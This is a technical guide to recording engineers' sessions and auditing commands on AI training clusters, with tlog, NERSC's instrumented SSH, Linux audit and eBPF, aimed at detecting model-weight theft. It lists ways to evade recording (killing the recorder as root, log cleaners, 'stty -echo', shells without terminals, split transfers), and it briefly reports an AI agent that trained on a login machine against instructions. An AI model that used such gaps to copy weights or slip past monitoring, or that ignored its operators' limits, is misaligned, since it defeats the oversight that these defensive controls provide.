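# Session Recording and Privileged Access Management for Engineers on AI Training Clusters

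## Who logs in to a training cluster, and what can be recorded

Session recording saves what passes between a user and a shell (the program that reads typed commands and starts other programs) so that someone can replay it later. Privileged access management is the set of rules and tools that decide who may use powerful accounts, when, and how that use is recorded. Both matter on the clusters where companies train AI models because many engineers and researchers there can read the model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer. The same people routinely copy weights for legitimate work, so a record of copying proves little by itself. The hard question is whether reviewers can use any record, or combination of records, to tell this copying from theft.

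### How people use a cluster

A training cluster is a large group of computers that work together as one machine. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides such a system into four zones. Users connect to a login node in the access zone, where they get a shell, edit code and request computing time. This zone often also contains data transfer nodes, which move files in and out. The computing zone can have anywhere from a few to tens of thousands of compute nodes, which in a training cluster are machines with GPUs. The storage zone provides file systems that all the nodes share. Only administrators may access the management zone, which runs the central services and keeps the logs.

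A researcher usually starts a training run by submitting a script to a scheduler, such as Slurm or Kubernetes, and stating how many nodes and GPUs and how much memory the job needs. The scheduler queues the job and assigns nodes to it, so it may start hours later with nobody logged in. For debugging, the researcher can instead reserve a compute node and work on it directly. In the draft of NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), a set of adapted security controls whose final version Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published in May 2026, users may reach only the compute nodes that the scheduler has assigned to them. The cluster in *Dalek* (2025) enforces a similar rule by refusing SSH (encrypted remote login) to anyone without a reservation and closing the user's shells when the reservation ends.

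Users cannot log in to the storage servers, but every node mounts the shared file system as an ordinary directory. A researcher whose account has permission to read a model's directory can read it from the login node and from any compute node she reserves. Limiting her time on a compute node therefore doesn't limit how long she can access the weights.

AI agents now use training clusters too. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent edited code, submitted Slurm jobs and read the results on a shared cluster. It once trained on a login machine despite instructions not to, and the researchers then installed a script that rejected training commands outside a Slurm job. When an agent works under a researcher's account, the cluster records its actions under the researcher's name.

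### Why researchers read weights every day

The most detailed public account of this work, *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), covers March to August 2023 on two Shanghai AI Laboratory clusters with 4,704 GPUs between them. In the newer cluster, pretraining made up 3.2% of the jobs and 94.0% of the GPU time. Evaluation jobs, which load a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model in training) and test it on a benchmark, made up 92.9% of the jobs and 0.8% of the GPU time. The trace contains about 20,000 GPU jobs, which works out to roughly a hundred evaluation jobs a day. The median GPU job lasted two minutes. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports the same pattern on a later cluster that also serves only language-model development, with small jobs dominating the job count and large ones the GPU time. On such a cluster, short jobs that read a complete set of weights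 are among the most common events.

Engineers and researchers handle weights for more than evaluation. Fine-tuning starts by loading weights and ends by writing new ones. When a long run crashed in Shanghai, engineers restarted it from the last checkpoint, in the early months by hand and sometimes at night. Researchers also convert checkpoints into smaller copies, in another format, for running the model rather than training it further. With the usual optimizer and number formats, the training program holds two bytes of weights and twelve bytes of optimizer state per parameter, so a full checkpoint of a one-trillion-parameter model could reach 14 TB, of which the weights are 2 TB.

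Software also copies weights without anyone starting the transfer. In reinforcement learning, one group of GPUs trains the model while another runs it to produce training data, and the second group constantly needs updated weights. The trainer in *FlashNext-RL* (2026) sends about 260 GB of weights to six inference engines after every step. The system in *TENT* (2026) updates trillion-parameter models across hundreds of GPUs within tens of seconds. According to *Every Step Evolves* (2025), older frameworks passed these weights through the shared file system, while newer ones send them directly from GPU to GPU. Large weight transfers inside a cluster are therefore a poor trigger for alerts, and a growing share of them bypasses the storage system.

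### The insider and the stolen account

Records address two dangers. An insider, such as an employee or contractor, may misuse legitimate access. If she logs in as herself and reads files she is permitted to read, the record is accurate but doesn't show her purpose. An outsider may also take over someone's account, in which case the record shows permitted actions but attributes them to the account's owner.

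Recent allegations at OpenAI involve both an insider and outside intruders. US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV. In the same story, the security firm Hacktron AI claimed that three of its researchers broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees in July and reached internal systems, including the main code repository. OpenAI said that this repository does not contain its model weights.

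The best-documented case involving clusters themselves dates from May 2020, when intruders moved through supercomputing centres across Europe. The European Grid Infrastructure's security team described an attacker "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *Crypto-Miners Take Out Supercomputers Working on #COVID19*). Davenport (2026), who led the response at the University of Bath, explains in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* why this was easy. Many users log in with SSH keys, a pair of files that replaces the password. Administrators hold the public half and cannot find out whether the user protects the private half with a passphrase. Two other files in the user's directory list the machines the user has visited and the settings for reaching others. Since heavy users collect accounts on as many clusters as they can,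 one poorly protected key could give an attacker access to several.

Privileged access management limits how much an insider or an intruder can reach. Standing access is permission that a person holds all the time, while just-in-time access is granted on request for a stated purpose and expires automatically. An intruder who takes over an account with standing access to the weights can reach them immediately. Under just-in-time access, the intruder must first file a request, which someone may notice, and under two-party authorization a second person must approve it. The request also states a purpose, which technical records lack, and reviewers can compare it with what the user then did. These steps cause delay, and if a hundred jobs a day load a checkpoint, nobody will approve each one with care.

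### Four places to observe from

Session recording captures the terminal, the text channel between a user and a shell. It gives a reviewer the most readable account, showing the commands as the user typed them and the responses on the screen, in order. But it covers only what appears as text. If a user runs a script, the recording shows the script's name and whatever it prints, but may not show the files it read or sent. A batch job has no terminal, so it leaves no session recording. A recording of a login can also stop hours before the program the user started, because tools such as tmux, which NIST suggests teaching to users, keep programs running after the connection ends.

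Activity can also be recorded in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which starts programs, opens files and makes network connections for all other software. Recording there covers batch jobs and notebooks as well as shells. Command auditing logs each program start, with the program's arguments and user, whether or not a terminal was involved. Linux can also log the login ID, a user number that is set at login and stays the same when the person switches accounts, so a command run as root (the account that may do anything) can still be traced to a person. A narrower form of command auditing is common among administrators. HPCwire (2023) reported that MIT had replaced its administrators' unrestricted root access with sudo, which runs commands with root's rights and keeps an audit trail.

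Kernel-level recording has gaps as well. A Python process that works for six hours appears as one program start and a long series of file reads, which don't show what it computed. Guo and colleagues warn that direct memory access between nodes may bypass the kernel and its protections, and GPU-to-GPU weight transfers commonly take such a path. Log volume is also a constraint, and the NIST draft puts compute nodes last in its order of priority for detailed logging, after the management, access and storage zones. That order makes sense for a defender who mainly fears a takeover of the cluster. It fits weight theft less well, because jobs load the weights on compute nodes, though NIST leaves room to log more where the risk is higher.

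The storage system serves every read of a weight file on shared storage, so its log can record the file, time, node and user number even when nobody typed a command. The log doesn't cover what happens after the data reach the node's memory, and evaluation and theft begin with the same read. The user number is also reliable only if the node that supplied it is. On most of these file systems, the node's own operating system enforces the permissions, and a rogue machine that mounts one has, in the words of Guo and colleagues, "complete control of all file system data".

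Someone monitoring the network can see the addresses at both ends of a transfer, its time and its size. Encryption hides the content, and an address identifies a machine, which many people may share. Where the scheduler gives whole nodes to one user, as in *LLload* (2024), the address and the scheduler's records together point to a person, but on a crowded login node they do not. The network's border is still the natural place to watch for egress, data leaving a protected environment. Legitimate traffic there is heavy, and NIST cautions that large flows to and from the access zone can overwhelm standard monitoring tools. A patient thief can also split the data into smaller transfers. *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* (Yee, CNN) describes someone who claimed to have taken 10 petabytes from a centre in Tianjin over about six months, though CNN could not verify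 this. One analyst said that spreading the extraction over many servers had made an alert less likely.

The scheduler also keeps its own records, which list every user's jobs but include little about their content. *OmniPilot* (2026) examined 500,000 jobs in a Slurm database and could identify only 903 as likely runs of vLLM, a common program for running language models. The database recorded utilization and exit states but not which model a job had loaded. The job scripts might have contained more detail, but the researchers did not read them because doing so would have intruded on users' privacy.

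### Why records must leave the machine

Anyone with root on a machine can edit its logs. In a warning that Davenport reproduces, staff from Britain's regional supercomputing centres told Bath on 13 May 2020 that their intruder had gained root with the help of a file named ".fonts" and had also used one named ".low", which they called "probably a toolkit for manipulating log files". Duo's *supercomputer sites still struggling after attacks* describes this pair, a loader with root privileges and a log cleaner, as typical of the 2020 intrusions that did not aim at mining cryptocurrency. Bath's system administrator saw no sign on the evening of 12 May that anyone had gained root, but by the next afternoon believed that the intruders had compromised the cluster. On 19 May Davenport still called it only "possibly compromised", was not certain which exploit the intruders had used, and could tell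 the university's leadership only that there was no evidence "either way" of whether anything was taken. He does not blame cleaned logs, but a log that the intruders could rewrite would not have settled whether anything was taken.

Clusters can protect logs from tampering by sending each entry, as it is created, to a log server that neither the user nor the machine they logged in to can alter. NIST recommends central logging partly because it makes logs easier to keep and manage. Some clusters have little choice but to log centrally because their nodes have no disks for storing logs.

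Sending logs to a separate server is not enough by itself. Guo and colleagues point out that, depending on the configuration, root on one compute node may amount to root on every system in the cluster, so the log server has to be outside the reach of the cluster's own root accounts. It also needs different administrators, or a malicious cluster administrator could edit the evidence of their own actions. The copy protects only entries that have already been sent, because an intruder with root can stop the sending or add false entries from then on. The record of the intruder's arrival survives, and a node that suddenly stops sending logs is a warning if someone is monitoring for it.

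Anyone assessing a recording system therefore has to ask what it records, whom it ties each record to, what it misses, who can switch it off, and what burdens it creates. These burdens include slower jobs, storage, reviewers' time, and less privacy for staff.

### One researcher's day

Suppose that a researcher does the following between morning and evening. None of it is unusual.

| Step | Where the work happens | Is there a terminal? |
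|---|---|---|
| She logs in by SSH and looks at last night's results | Login node | Yes |
| She opens a Jupyter notebook, a web page in which she writes and runs code | Compute node | Not for the notebook's code; the page also offers a terminal |
| She submits a batch job | Login node for the submission, compute nodes for the job | For the submission only |
| She connects the code editor on her laptop to the cluster | Laptop, with a helper program on the cluster | Only if she opens one in the editor |
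| She copies a model's weights to another cluster for evaluation | Login node or data transfer node | Only if she starts the copy from a shell |

*Jupyter as Common Technology Platform for Interactive HPC Services* (Milligan, 2018) describes a notebook service at the University of Minnesota. The user logs in through a web page, and the notebook server then starts as a batch job on the cluster. Her code runs in a separate process that Jupyter calls a kernel, which is unrelated to the Linux kernel. Without using SSH, she can read any file her account can access.

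The model in the last step has one trillion parameters, so at two bytes each its weights take up 2 TB. The engineer is allowed to read them, evaluating models is her job, and the second cluster she copies them to belongs to the same company. An intruder in her account could read the same files and use the same copy command with a different destination.

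## Recording terminals on login nodes: tlog

tlog is a free program that records what passes through a terminal and can replay it later. Red Hat ships it with Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL), a Linux distribution that many companies run on their servers. An administrator whose login nodes run RHEL can therefore start recording by installing one package and changing a few settings. FreeIPA's *Session Recording*, the original design from an open-source project for managing user accounts, did not have researchers in mind. It describes companies in finance and health care that hire outside firms to run their computers and must be able to prove what a contractor or employee did on them.

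### From login to recording

Each Linux account has a login shell, the program that the system starts when the user logs in. tlog takes that program's place. On RHEL the System Security Services Daemon (SSSD), a background service that supplies information about user accounts, makes the switch. According to SSSD's manual page and the FreeIPA design, a login then runs as follows:

1. The researcher connects by SSH and proves her identity. The SSH server looks up her login shell, and SSSD returns `tlog-rec-session` instead of, say, `/bin/bash`.
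2. SSSD puts the name of her real shell in an environment variable, a named value that programs in the session can read.
3. The SSH server starts `tlog-rec-session`, which by default prints a notice that it is recording.
4. `tlog-rec-session` opens a new pseudo-terminal, starts her real shell under it, and passes text back and forth between that shell and her own terminal.
5. It copies the passing text into messages in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields, and writes them to the system journal, the log that most Linux systems keep. It sends a message once the data exceed 2,048 bytes, or after ten seconds.

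The engineer still gets her usual shell. Scribery's *Tlog*, the guide from the project that develops the program, advises running the recorder under a dedicated user account so that the people it records cannot interfere with it. The account also helps against forgery, because any program can write to the log under the name `tlog-rec-session`, but a log server that accepts only messages from the recorder's user ID will reject the fakes.

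### One record, and how to replay it

tlog's format description includes an example in which a user pastes the command `date` into a terminal. The message has these fields:

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `ver` | 2.1 | Version of the message format |
| `host` | server.example.com | Machine that made the recording |
| `rec` | e843f158… (shortened here) | Identifier shared by all messages of this recording |
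| `user` | johndoe | Recorded user |
| `term` | xterm | Type of terminal |
| `session` | 324 | Number of the login session in the kernel's audit system |
| `id` | 23 | This is the 23rd message of the recording |
| `pos` | 345349 | Milliseconds since the recording began, here almost six minutes |
| `time` | 1600718060.667 | Clock time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 21 September 2020 |
| `timing` | `=80x24<5+1>6+3>30+6>20` | Order, length and delay of each piece of text |
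| `in_txt` | `date\r` | What the user typed; `\r` is the Enter key |
| `out_txt` | The word `date`, the date and time, a new prompt | What appeared on the screen |
| `in_bin`, `out_bin` | Empty | Bytes that are not valid characters |

The `timing` field allows playback at the original pace. The window is 80 columns wide and 24 rows high. The user sends five characters, `date` and Enter, and one millisecond later six characters appear on the screen. The 30 characters of the date line follow three milliseconds later, and the 20 characters of the new prompt six milliseconds after that. `date` appears in both the input and the output because a terminal normally echoes what the user types.

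The journal adds the login ID and session number, among other fields, to each message. The kernel's audit records contain the same two numbers, so a reviewer can match what appeared on the screen with the programs and files involved. FreeIPA planned a viewer that would show the recordings and audit records together.

A reviewer replays a session by giving `tlog-play` the recording's identifier. The program reads the messages from the journal, a file or the search database Elasticsearch, and redraws the session in the reviewer's terminal. The reviewer can pause, change the speed, jump forward, or follow a session still in progress, but cannot rewind. If a message is missing or out of order, `tlog-play` stops unless the reviewer has set it to continue, so a gap in a recording is hard to overlook.

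### Whom to record, and the problem of passwords

SSSD's `scope` setting has three values. The default, `none`, records nobody; `some` records only listed users and groups; and `all` records everyone except those on an exclusion list. On a training cluster, the natural choice is to record the group that may read the weights, though selecting by group slows account lookups considerably, according to SSSD's manual. The sample settings in the RHEL 10 chapter *Configuring session recording by using the CLI*, from Red Hat, put exclusions under `some`, where they have no effect according to the same manual, so anyone who copies the sample may record people they meant to leave out.

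By default, tlog records what appears on the screen but not what the user types. Red Hat's *Getting started with Session Recording on RHEL*, the guide for RHEL 8, explains that this is because tlog stores every password in plaintext when input recording is on. With input recording off, ordinary commands are still recorded because the terminal echoes them to the screen. Password prompts turn the echo off, which keeps the password out of the recording.

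The default still has two weaknesses. It records any secret that appears on the screen, such as an access token that a researcher pastes into a command or a private key that she displays. A user can also turn off echo with `stty -echo`. The recording shows her doing this, but after that it contains only her commands' output, not the commands. Recording input would close this second gap, but it would also capture passwords, including those for other organisations' systems. For most clusters, the default with an alert on `stty -echo` seems better. Either way, the recordings need close protection, and Red Hat's RHEL 8 guide says that only administrators can open them.

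### The limits that Red Hat lists

Red Hat's RHEL 10 chapter lists five limits, including that root can disable or bypass the recorder and that, with the default settings, a reboot erases every recording. These limits contradict the chapter's description of the recording as "unchangeable".

A site can protect recordings from root users by sending each message to a log server they don't control, and by letting administrators run single commands with sudo instead of giving them a root shell. Scribery's guide explains how to forward the messages with rsyslog, a standard logging program. The administrator must first raise rsyslog's maximum message size to 3 kB so that tlog's messages fit. Because tlog holds text in memory for up to ten seconds, an intruder who gains root and immediately kills the recorder can still keep the last few seconds from leaving the machine.

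The journal is kept only in memory by default, so recordings are lost on reboot. Administrators can configure it to write to disk, or rely on forwarding if a node has no disk.

tlog cannot tell apart the terminal windows in a GNOME desktop because they all share one audit session number, and Red Hat doesn't support recording them. FreeIPA's approach was to record whole graphical sessions by other means. A simpler option for a cluster is to offer no desktops on its login nodes. If it does offer them, command auditing in the kernel still covers the programs that people start from a desktop.

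The fourth limit is that tlog records only on the machine where the shell runs, so a login node with tlog does not record a researcher's direct connection from her laptop to another host. The administrator has to set up recording on every machine that accepts logins, including compute nodes that researchers reserve for debugging. If the researcher instead connects through a recorded login node, that node's recording includes what the remote machine prints, because the text passes through her terminal.

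When a recorded user watches the journal live, tlog's records of her screen appear on that screen and produce new records in turn. This feedback loop is more a nuisance than a gap. Red Hat suggests filtering out tlog's lines or limiting its output rate. According to the manual page for the recorder's settings, a rate limit can either slow the terminal down (`delay`) or discard whatever exceeds the limit (`drop`). The default, `pass`, applies no limit. Rate limiting needs care because, under `drop`, a user could hide commands by flooding the screen with text.

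Like any session recording, tlog also misses batch jobs, notebook code and programs left running in tmux, which Red Hat's list does not mention.

### Documentation and maintenance

Red Hat's instructions have changed little between RHEL versions. RHEL 8 has a separate guide, while RHEL 9 and RHEL 10 each have a single chapter on the subject. The RHEL 8 guide lists the web console, a browser page for managing and replaying recordings, as one of three main components, while the later chapters mention it as an optional package. The RHEL 8 guide also says without qualification that a reboot erases all recordings, while the later chapters attribute the loss to the journal's default configuration. The RHEL 9 version of *Configuring session recording by using the CLI* has the same limits, steps and doubtful sample as the RHEL 10 version.

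The oldest text is the most useful on passwords. The RHEL 9 and 10 chapters say only that input recording is off "for security reasons", and don't warn administrators about plaintext passwords if they turn it on.

tlog is still maintained, but it changes little. Scribery's *Releases* ends with version 14, and the earlier entries mostly list small fixes. In early 2025 the code-tracking site ecosyste.ms showed 110 open issues and a last change on 5 February, and later that spring RepositoryStats' *Scribery / tlog* showed a commit about a month old. The *tlog* page for Fedora, the community distribution from which RHEL derives, also lists version 14. Red Hat still documents tlog for RHEL 10, which probably matters more to a cluster operator than the pace of new releases. But a company that wants new features, such as a player that can rewind, will probably have to write them itself.

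### Recording inside sudo

Sudo, which MIT's administrators use to run commands as root, can also make recordings. With the options `log_input` and `log_output` enabled, sudo runs each command in its own pseudo-terminal and saves the input and output, which an administrator can replay with `sudoreplay`. Each recording covers one command rather than a whole login, so it is short and tied to one named person's use of root. If the command opens a root shell, the recording covers everything in that shell, but root can then tamper with the local copy, as with tlog. Recording input can also capture passwords, as it can with tlog.

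The larger gap for weight theft is that researchers seldom need sudo. A researcher whose account has permission to read the weights can copy them without it, so sudo will not log the copying. Sudo's logging suits the small group of administrators, but tlog or something like it has to cover everyone else.

### Recording inside the SSH server: NERSC

The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), which runs supercomputers for the US Department of Energy, built its recorder into the SSH server. Its security staff had long monitored logins by reading network traffic, but could no longer do so once users moved to encrypted SSH. Because the SSH server has to decrypt the traffic anyway, NERSC modified it to send a copy of the decrypted text to a separate machine, where the intrusion detection system Bro (now called Zeek) analysed it. NERSC (2008) announced the installation that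 September.

The fullest account is *Local System Security via SSHD Instrumentation* (about 2011) by Campbell, one of the system's developers. By then the modified server had run for nearly three years on about 350 machines, with some 4,000 user accounts and an average of 52,000 logins a day. Campbell's *Looking for Ghosts in the Machine* (2015) reports 400 to 425 systems and 30 to 50 million log lines a day.

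NERSC recorded more than tlog does. It logged keystrokes as well as screen output, the fingerprints of the SSH keys that users presented, commands sent without an interactive login, SFTP operations, and requests to tunnel other network traffic through the SSH connection. A tunnel can carry data out of a cluster without any text appearing in a terminal, so tlog would not record it. NERSC logged only the request for a tunnel, not the data sent through it.

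To limit the volume of data, the server recorded only the first 15 lines or 64 kB of output after each input from the user. On connections without a terminal, it sampled 1,024 bytes and stopped recording if more than 30% of the characters were unprintable, because the data were probably a binary file. Otherwise it recorded up to half a megabyte. In Campbell's test, a set of 13 remote commands took 43.03 seconds with the modified server and 42.78 with the original, an increase of 0.6%, and file copies were not measurably slower. *Experiences with High Performance Intrusion Detection in the HPC Environment* (Mellander and Campbell, 2011) reports that if the link to the analysis machine fails, the server discards the security data and lets the session continue.

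Raw keystrokes are awkward to search. In Campbell's example, a user types `lz`, presses backspace and types `s`. The log includes the `z` and the backspace code, so a plain search for `ls` finds nothing. tlog's text also contains typing errors and backspace codes, so anyone searching it for copy commands has to reconstruct the typed line first.

#### What NERSC caught

Campbell credits the system with revealing about three dozen stolen accounts between 2009 and 2011. In the best-documented case, from March 2009, two intruders shared one login and typed messages to each other in it while they looked for a way to gain root. *Instrumented SSH* (Campbell and Lant, 2009) prints the machine's accounting log of the programs that ran that evening, which shows an editor, a compiler and a few other ordinary tools, and nothing that would have raised suspicion.

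The command `unset HISTFILE`, which stops the shell from saving its command history, triggered the first alert. The shell runs this command itself without starting a program, so the accounting log had no entry for it. Three more alerts followed when the intruders opened the source code of a known hacking tool in an editor. They reached 19 systems but never gained root.

NERSC also learned from attackers that the first version of its recorder missed shells opened with `ssh user@host sh -i`. This command opens a working shell without a terminal and so bypasses some of the system's login records. NERSC then extended the recorder to cover connections without a terminal.

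Campbell calls the three dozen cases "more of an anecdotal story" than a test because NERSC had no control group. He also doesn't report how many intruders the system missed or how many false alarms it raised. The cases are still good evidence that terminal text can expose a stolen account when the thief behaves like a hacker. They are much weaker evidence that it can expose an insider, because NERSC's rules looked for attack tools and commands that honest users rarely type, and a researcher can copy weights she is allowed to read without using either.

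#### What NERSC told its users

NERSC records keystrokes, which tlog does not do by default, so its recordings can capture passwords. An optional filter discards whatever a user types right after "Password:" or "Passphrase:" appears on the screen. Campbell and Lant call it fairly effective but not foolproof, since some programs use other prompts. NERSC still warns users that recordings may contain passwords. It also tells them that it records any session they open from its machines to another institution, and advises them not to use NERSC as a stepping stone.

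The centre let its major groups take part in the design and code review, announced the change at user meetings and by email, and displays a notice at login. An AI company that records its researchers could do the same, and would also have to decide who may read the recordings and for how long.

### The researcher's day in tlog

Suppose the login node in the running example records every user with tlog's default settings and forwards the messages. When the researcher logs in and looks at last night's results, tlog records her user name, her commands and every page of results she displays. It records nothing from her notebook, because she opens it through a web page and the code runs on a compute node. For the batch job, it records the submission command and the job number that Slurm prints, but not what the script does. If she opens several terminals in her laptop's code editor, they probably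 share one audit session number, as windows on a desktop do, and tlog may record at most one of them.

The copy of the weights leaves the clearest trace, provided that she types the command herself. The recording might contain this line:

`rsync -a --progress /models/m1/ eval2:/models/m1/`

It shows the time, the source directory and a destination called `eval2`, then a progress display with the amount of data. At 1 GB per second, the 2 TB take about 33 minutes, and tlog records the display to the end if she stays connected. With a script that prints nothing, the recording would not show the destination or the amount.

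The name `eval2` can come from the SSH settings file in her own directory, where she can assign it any address. An insider, or an intruder in her account, could point it at a machine outside the company. To find out where the weights went, a reviewer needs the network address the login node connected to, which never appeared on the screen.

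## Auditing commands in the kernel: Linux audit and eBPF on GPU nodes

The kernel has the network address that a terminal recording lacks. Whenever a program starts another program, opens a file or connects to another machine, it makes a system call, a request to the kernel. Linux audit and eBPF can both be used to record this activity. Linux audit is a part of the kernel that records system calls according to a list of rules, and a companion program, auditd, writes the log. eBPF is a general way to run small, checked programs inside the kernel, and several security tools use it to observe processes, files and connections.

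### From system call to log file

*Ellipsis* (2022), a study of auditing on real-time systems, describes how Linux audit records system calls. The kernel checks each call against the administrator's rules. If a rule matches, the kernel puts an event in a memory buffer and lets the program continue. Two background processes, kauditd and auditd, then move events from the buffer to the log. If auditd isn't running, the events go to the kernel's general message log, according to Teleport, which sells access gateways. Programs don't normally wait for the log writers, so busy programs can fill the buffer faster than auditd empties it.

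Two numbers link an audit event to a person's login. Every process the user starts inherits the login ID (`auid`), as Red Hat's *Audit System Reference* explains. The session number (`ses`) identifies a particular login, so a reviewer can separate two sessions of the same researcher. Background services start without a login and so have no login ID. The audit system stores -1 for them, which appears in the log as 4294967295 because, according to the Linux manual page *audit.rules(7)*, the system treats user numbers as unsigned.

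### Rules for a GPU node

The following rules log program starts, reads of a weights directory called `/models`, and outgoing connections:

```
-D
-b 8192
-f 1
--loginuid-immutable
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve -S execveat -k cmd
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/models -F perm=r -k weights
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S connect -F saddr_fam=2 -k net
-e 2
```

The Linux manual page *auditctl(8)* documents each option:

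- `-D` deletes any rules that are already loaded.
- `-b 8192` lets 8,192 records wait in the buffer. The default is 64, which holds only about ten program starts, since each produces about six records.
- `-f 1` makes the kernel print a warning when it cannot record an event. The manual suggests `-f 2` for secure environments, but that setting crashes the machine, and on a compute node the crash would usually stop a training run on all its other nodes too.
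- `--loginuid-immutable` stops everyone, including root, from changing a login ID once the system has set it. It can cause problems in some containers, so administrators should test it first.
- The `cmd` rule logs every program start. `always,exit` writes the record when the system call ends, so that the record includes the result. `arch=b64` selects the 64-bit system calls, and a node that also runs 32-bit programs needs a copy of each rule with `b32`.
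- The `weights` rule logs each time a program opens a file under `/models` for reading. It doesn't log the reads that follow, because they would overwhelm the log. The record therefore names the file but not how much of it the program read.
- The `net` rule logs IPv4 connections with their destination address. IPv6 needs a second rule.
- `-e 2` locks the configuration until the next reboot. The kernel refuses any later attempt to change it, and logs the attempt.

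Many published rules, including an example in Red Hat's *Is there any system performance penalty to enable auditing*, add the condition `auid!=4294967295`. This condition excludes processes without a login ID, which reduces noise from background services. On a GPU node it may also exclude batch jobs, because a job has a login ID only if the scheduler sets one. Omitting the condition there seems worth the extra noise.

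Linux audit rules cannot match text in a command's arguments because the kernel receives only the text's memory address. Alerts that depend on that text, such as one for a copy to an unknown host, have to run later on the log server.

### One program start, field by field

With these rules on the login node, the copy command in the running example would produce an event like this one, shortened here:

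```
type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1791385331.480:90214): arch=c000003e syscall=59
  success=yes exit=0 ppid=41102 pid=41207 auid=10452 uid=10452
  tty=pts3 ses=324 comm="rsync" exe="/usr/bin/rsync" key="cmd"
type=EXECVE msg=audit(1791385331.480:90214): argc=5 a0="rsync" a1="-a"
  a2="--progress" a3="/models/m1/" a4="eval2:/models/m1/"
type=CWD msg=audit(1791385331.480:90214): cwd="/home/lin"
```

The three records share a timestamp and a serial number (90214), which identify them as parts of one event. The timestamp, counted as in tlog's records, converts to 15:02:11 UTC on 7 October 2026.

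In the `SYSCALL` record, `arch=c000003e` means a 64-bit Intel or AMD machine, where system call 59 is `execve`, which starts a program. `success=yes` and `exit=0` show that the program started, but not that the copy finished. `pid` is the process number of `rsync`, and `ppid` is the process number of its parent, her shell. `auid` is her login ID, and `uid` is the account the program runs as. If she had used sudo, `uid` would be 0 and `auid` would still be 10452. `tty` is her terminal, which would be `(none)` for a batch job. `ses` is the session number, `comm` is the program's short name, `exe` is its full path, and `key` is the label from the rule.

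The `EXECVE` record holds the command's five words, and the `CWD` record holds the directory where the engineer ran it. A full event also has records for the program file.

`rsync` then starts `ssh` to reach the other machine, which produces a second event with `ppid=41207`. When `ssh` connects, the `net` rule adds a third event, whose address field begins `saddr=020000160A140507`. This is hexadecimal for IPv4, port 22 and the address 10.20.5.7, so the reviewer can identify the destination without knowing how her SSH settings define `eval2`.

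Linux audit also records refused attempts. Red Hat's *Understanding Audit log files* shows the event logged when an ordinary user tries to display a protected settings file with `cat`. The event has `success=no` and `exit=-13`, the code for "permission denied".

### How eBPF differs

An administrator can add eBPF programs to a running kernel without changing its code. According to *eBeeMetrics* (2026), each program attaches to a hook, a defined point in the kernel, and runs whenever the event there occurs. It passes its results to ordinary software through shared memory, such as a ring buffer. Before loading a program, the kernel verifies that it will end and use memory safely, so the program cannot crash the operating system, according to Sekar, Kimm and Aich in *eAudit* (2024).

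Linux audit has a fixed record format and a fixed list of conditions for filtering events, whereas an eBPF programmer chooses which kernel data to collect and which events to keep. This matters most for containers, the isolated environments where many clusters run jobs. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain et al., 2026) points out that Linux audit is older than containers and records nothing about them. An eBPF program can read which container a process belongs to, or attach to a single container so that it never runs for the others.

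Houssel and colleagues measured how much CPU time this filtering saves. They ran two identical containers that each started 50,000 programs, and monitored only one. Attaching the monitoring program to just that container raised CPU time by 0.45%. Running it for both containers and having it discard the unwanted events raised CPU time by 0.85%, and discarding them outside the kernel raised it by 1.66%.

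Researchers have published ways to mislead monitors that rely on system calls. To counter this, Houssel and colleagues favour attaching monitors to the kernel's own permission checks, known as Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks.

### The same command in Tetragon

Tetragon is an open-source tool that lets administrators use eBPF without writing eBPF programs. By default, it reports when programs start and exit. To monitor anything else, the administrator writes a policy in YAML, a plain-text settings format, and Tetragon turns it into eBPF programs. A policy for the running example would name the kernel function that checks permission to open a file, and report only attempts to open files whose paths begin with `/models/`. Policies can also block actions.

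Suppose the researcher types the same `rsync` command in a container on a GPU node that Kubernetes manages. Tetragon would report something like this, again shortened:

```
{"process_exec": {
  "process": {"pid": 52699, "uid": 10452, "auid": 4294967295,
    "cwd": "/workspace", "binary": "/usr/bin/rsync",
    "arguments": "-a --progress /models/m1/ eval2:/models/m1/",
    "start_time": "2026-10-07T15:02:11.480Z",
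    "pod": {"namespace": "evals", "name": "eval-m1-0",
      "container": {"name": "eval"}}},
  "parent": {"binary": "/bin/bash"}},
 "node_name": "gpu-017"}
```

The program, arguments and user number are the same as in the audit event, but the directory is one inside the container. The new field, `pod`, names the group of containers that Kubernetes runs together, here `eval-m1-0`. Of the thirteen tools that Houssel and colleagues compared, only Tetragon and Tracee record such Kubernetes information. The login ID is empty because Kubernetes started the shell without a login on the node. To identify the person, the reviewer has to check Kubernetes' own records for who opened a shell in that pod.

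Falco, another open-source tool, also combines process and container data. In an example from Sysdig, the company behind it, a rule raises an alert when someone runs the network scanner `nmap` on the host rather than in a container. Teleport's gateway also uses eBPF.

### What observation costs

Monitoring program starts adds little CPU overhead, but monitoring file activity adds more. Houssel and colleagues ran three workloads ten times each on a 24-core machine, with eBPF programs attached to LSM hooks. CPU time rose by 1.13% when the workload started 50,000 programs and by 0.89% when it opened 50,000 web connections, but by 7.27% when it wrote 50,000 files. *eBPF-Based Cybersecurity Mechanisms* (Kostopoulos and Tsakonas, 2026) reviews 54 studies and reports a median CPU overhead of 2.4%, with 10 to 20% on the busiest kernel paths.

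*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) timed a single file open on a laptop. The open took 1,318 nanoseconds without monitoring, and a monitor added about 240, mostly to work out the file's full path. The monitor's program stopped before that step for processes it did not target. A monitored job that opens ten million files would use about 2.4 more seconds of CPU time, spread over many cores. Storing the events is the larger problem. Red Hat's `cat` event takes more than 600 bytes, so ten million like it would fill over 6 GB.

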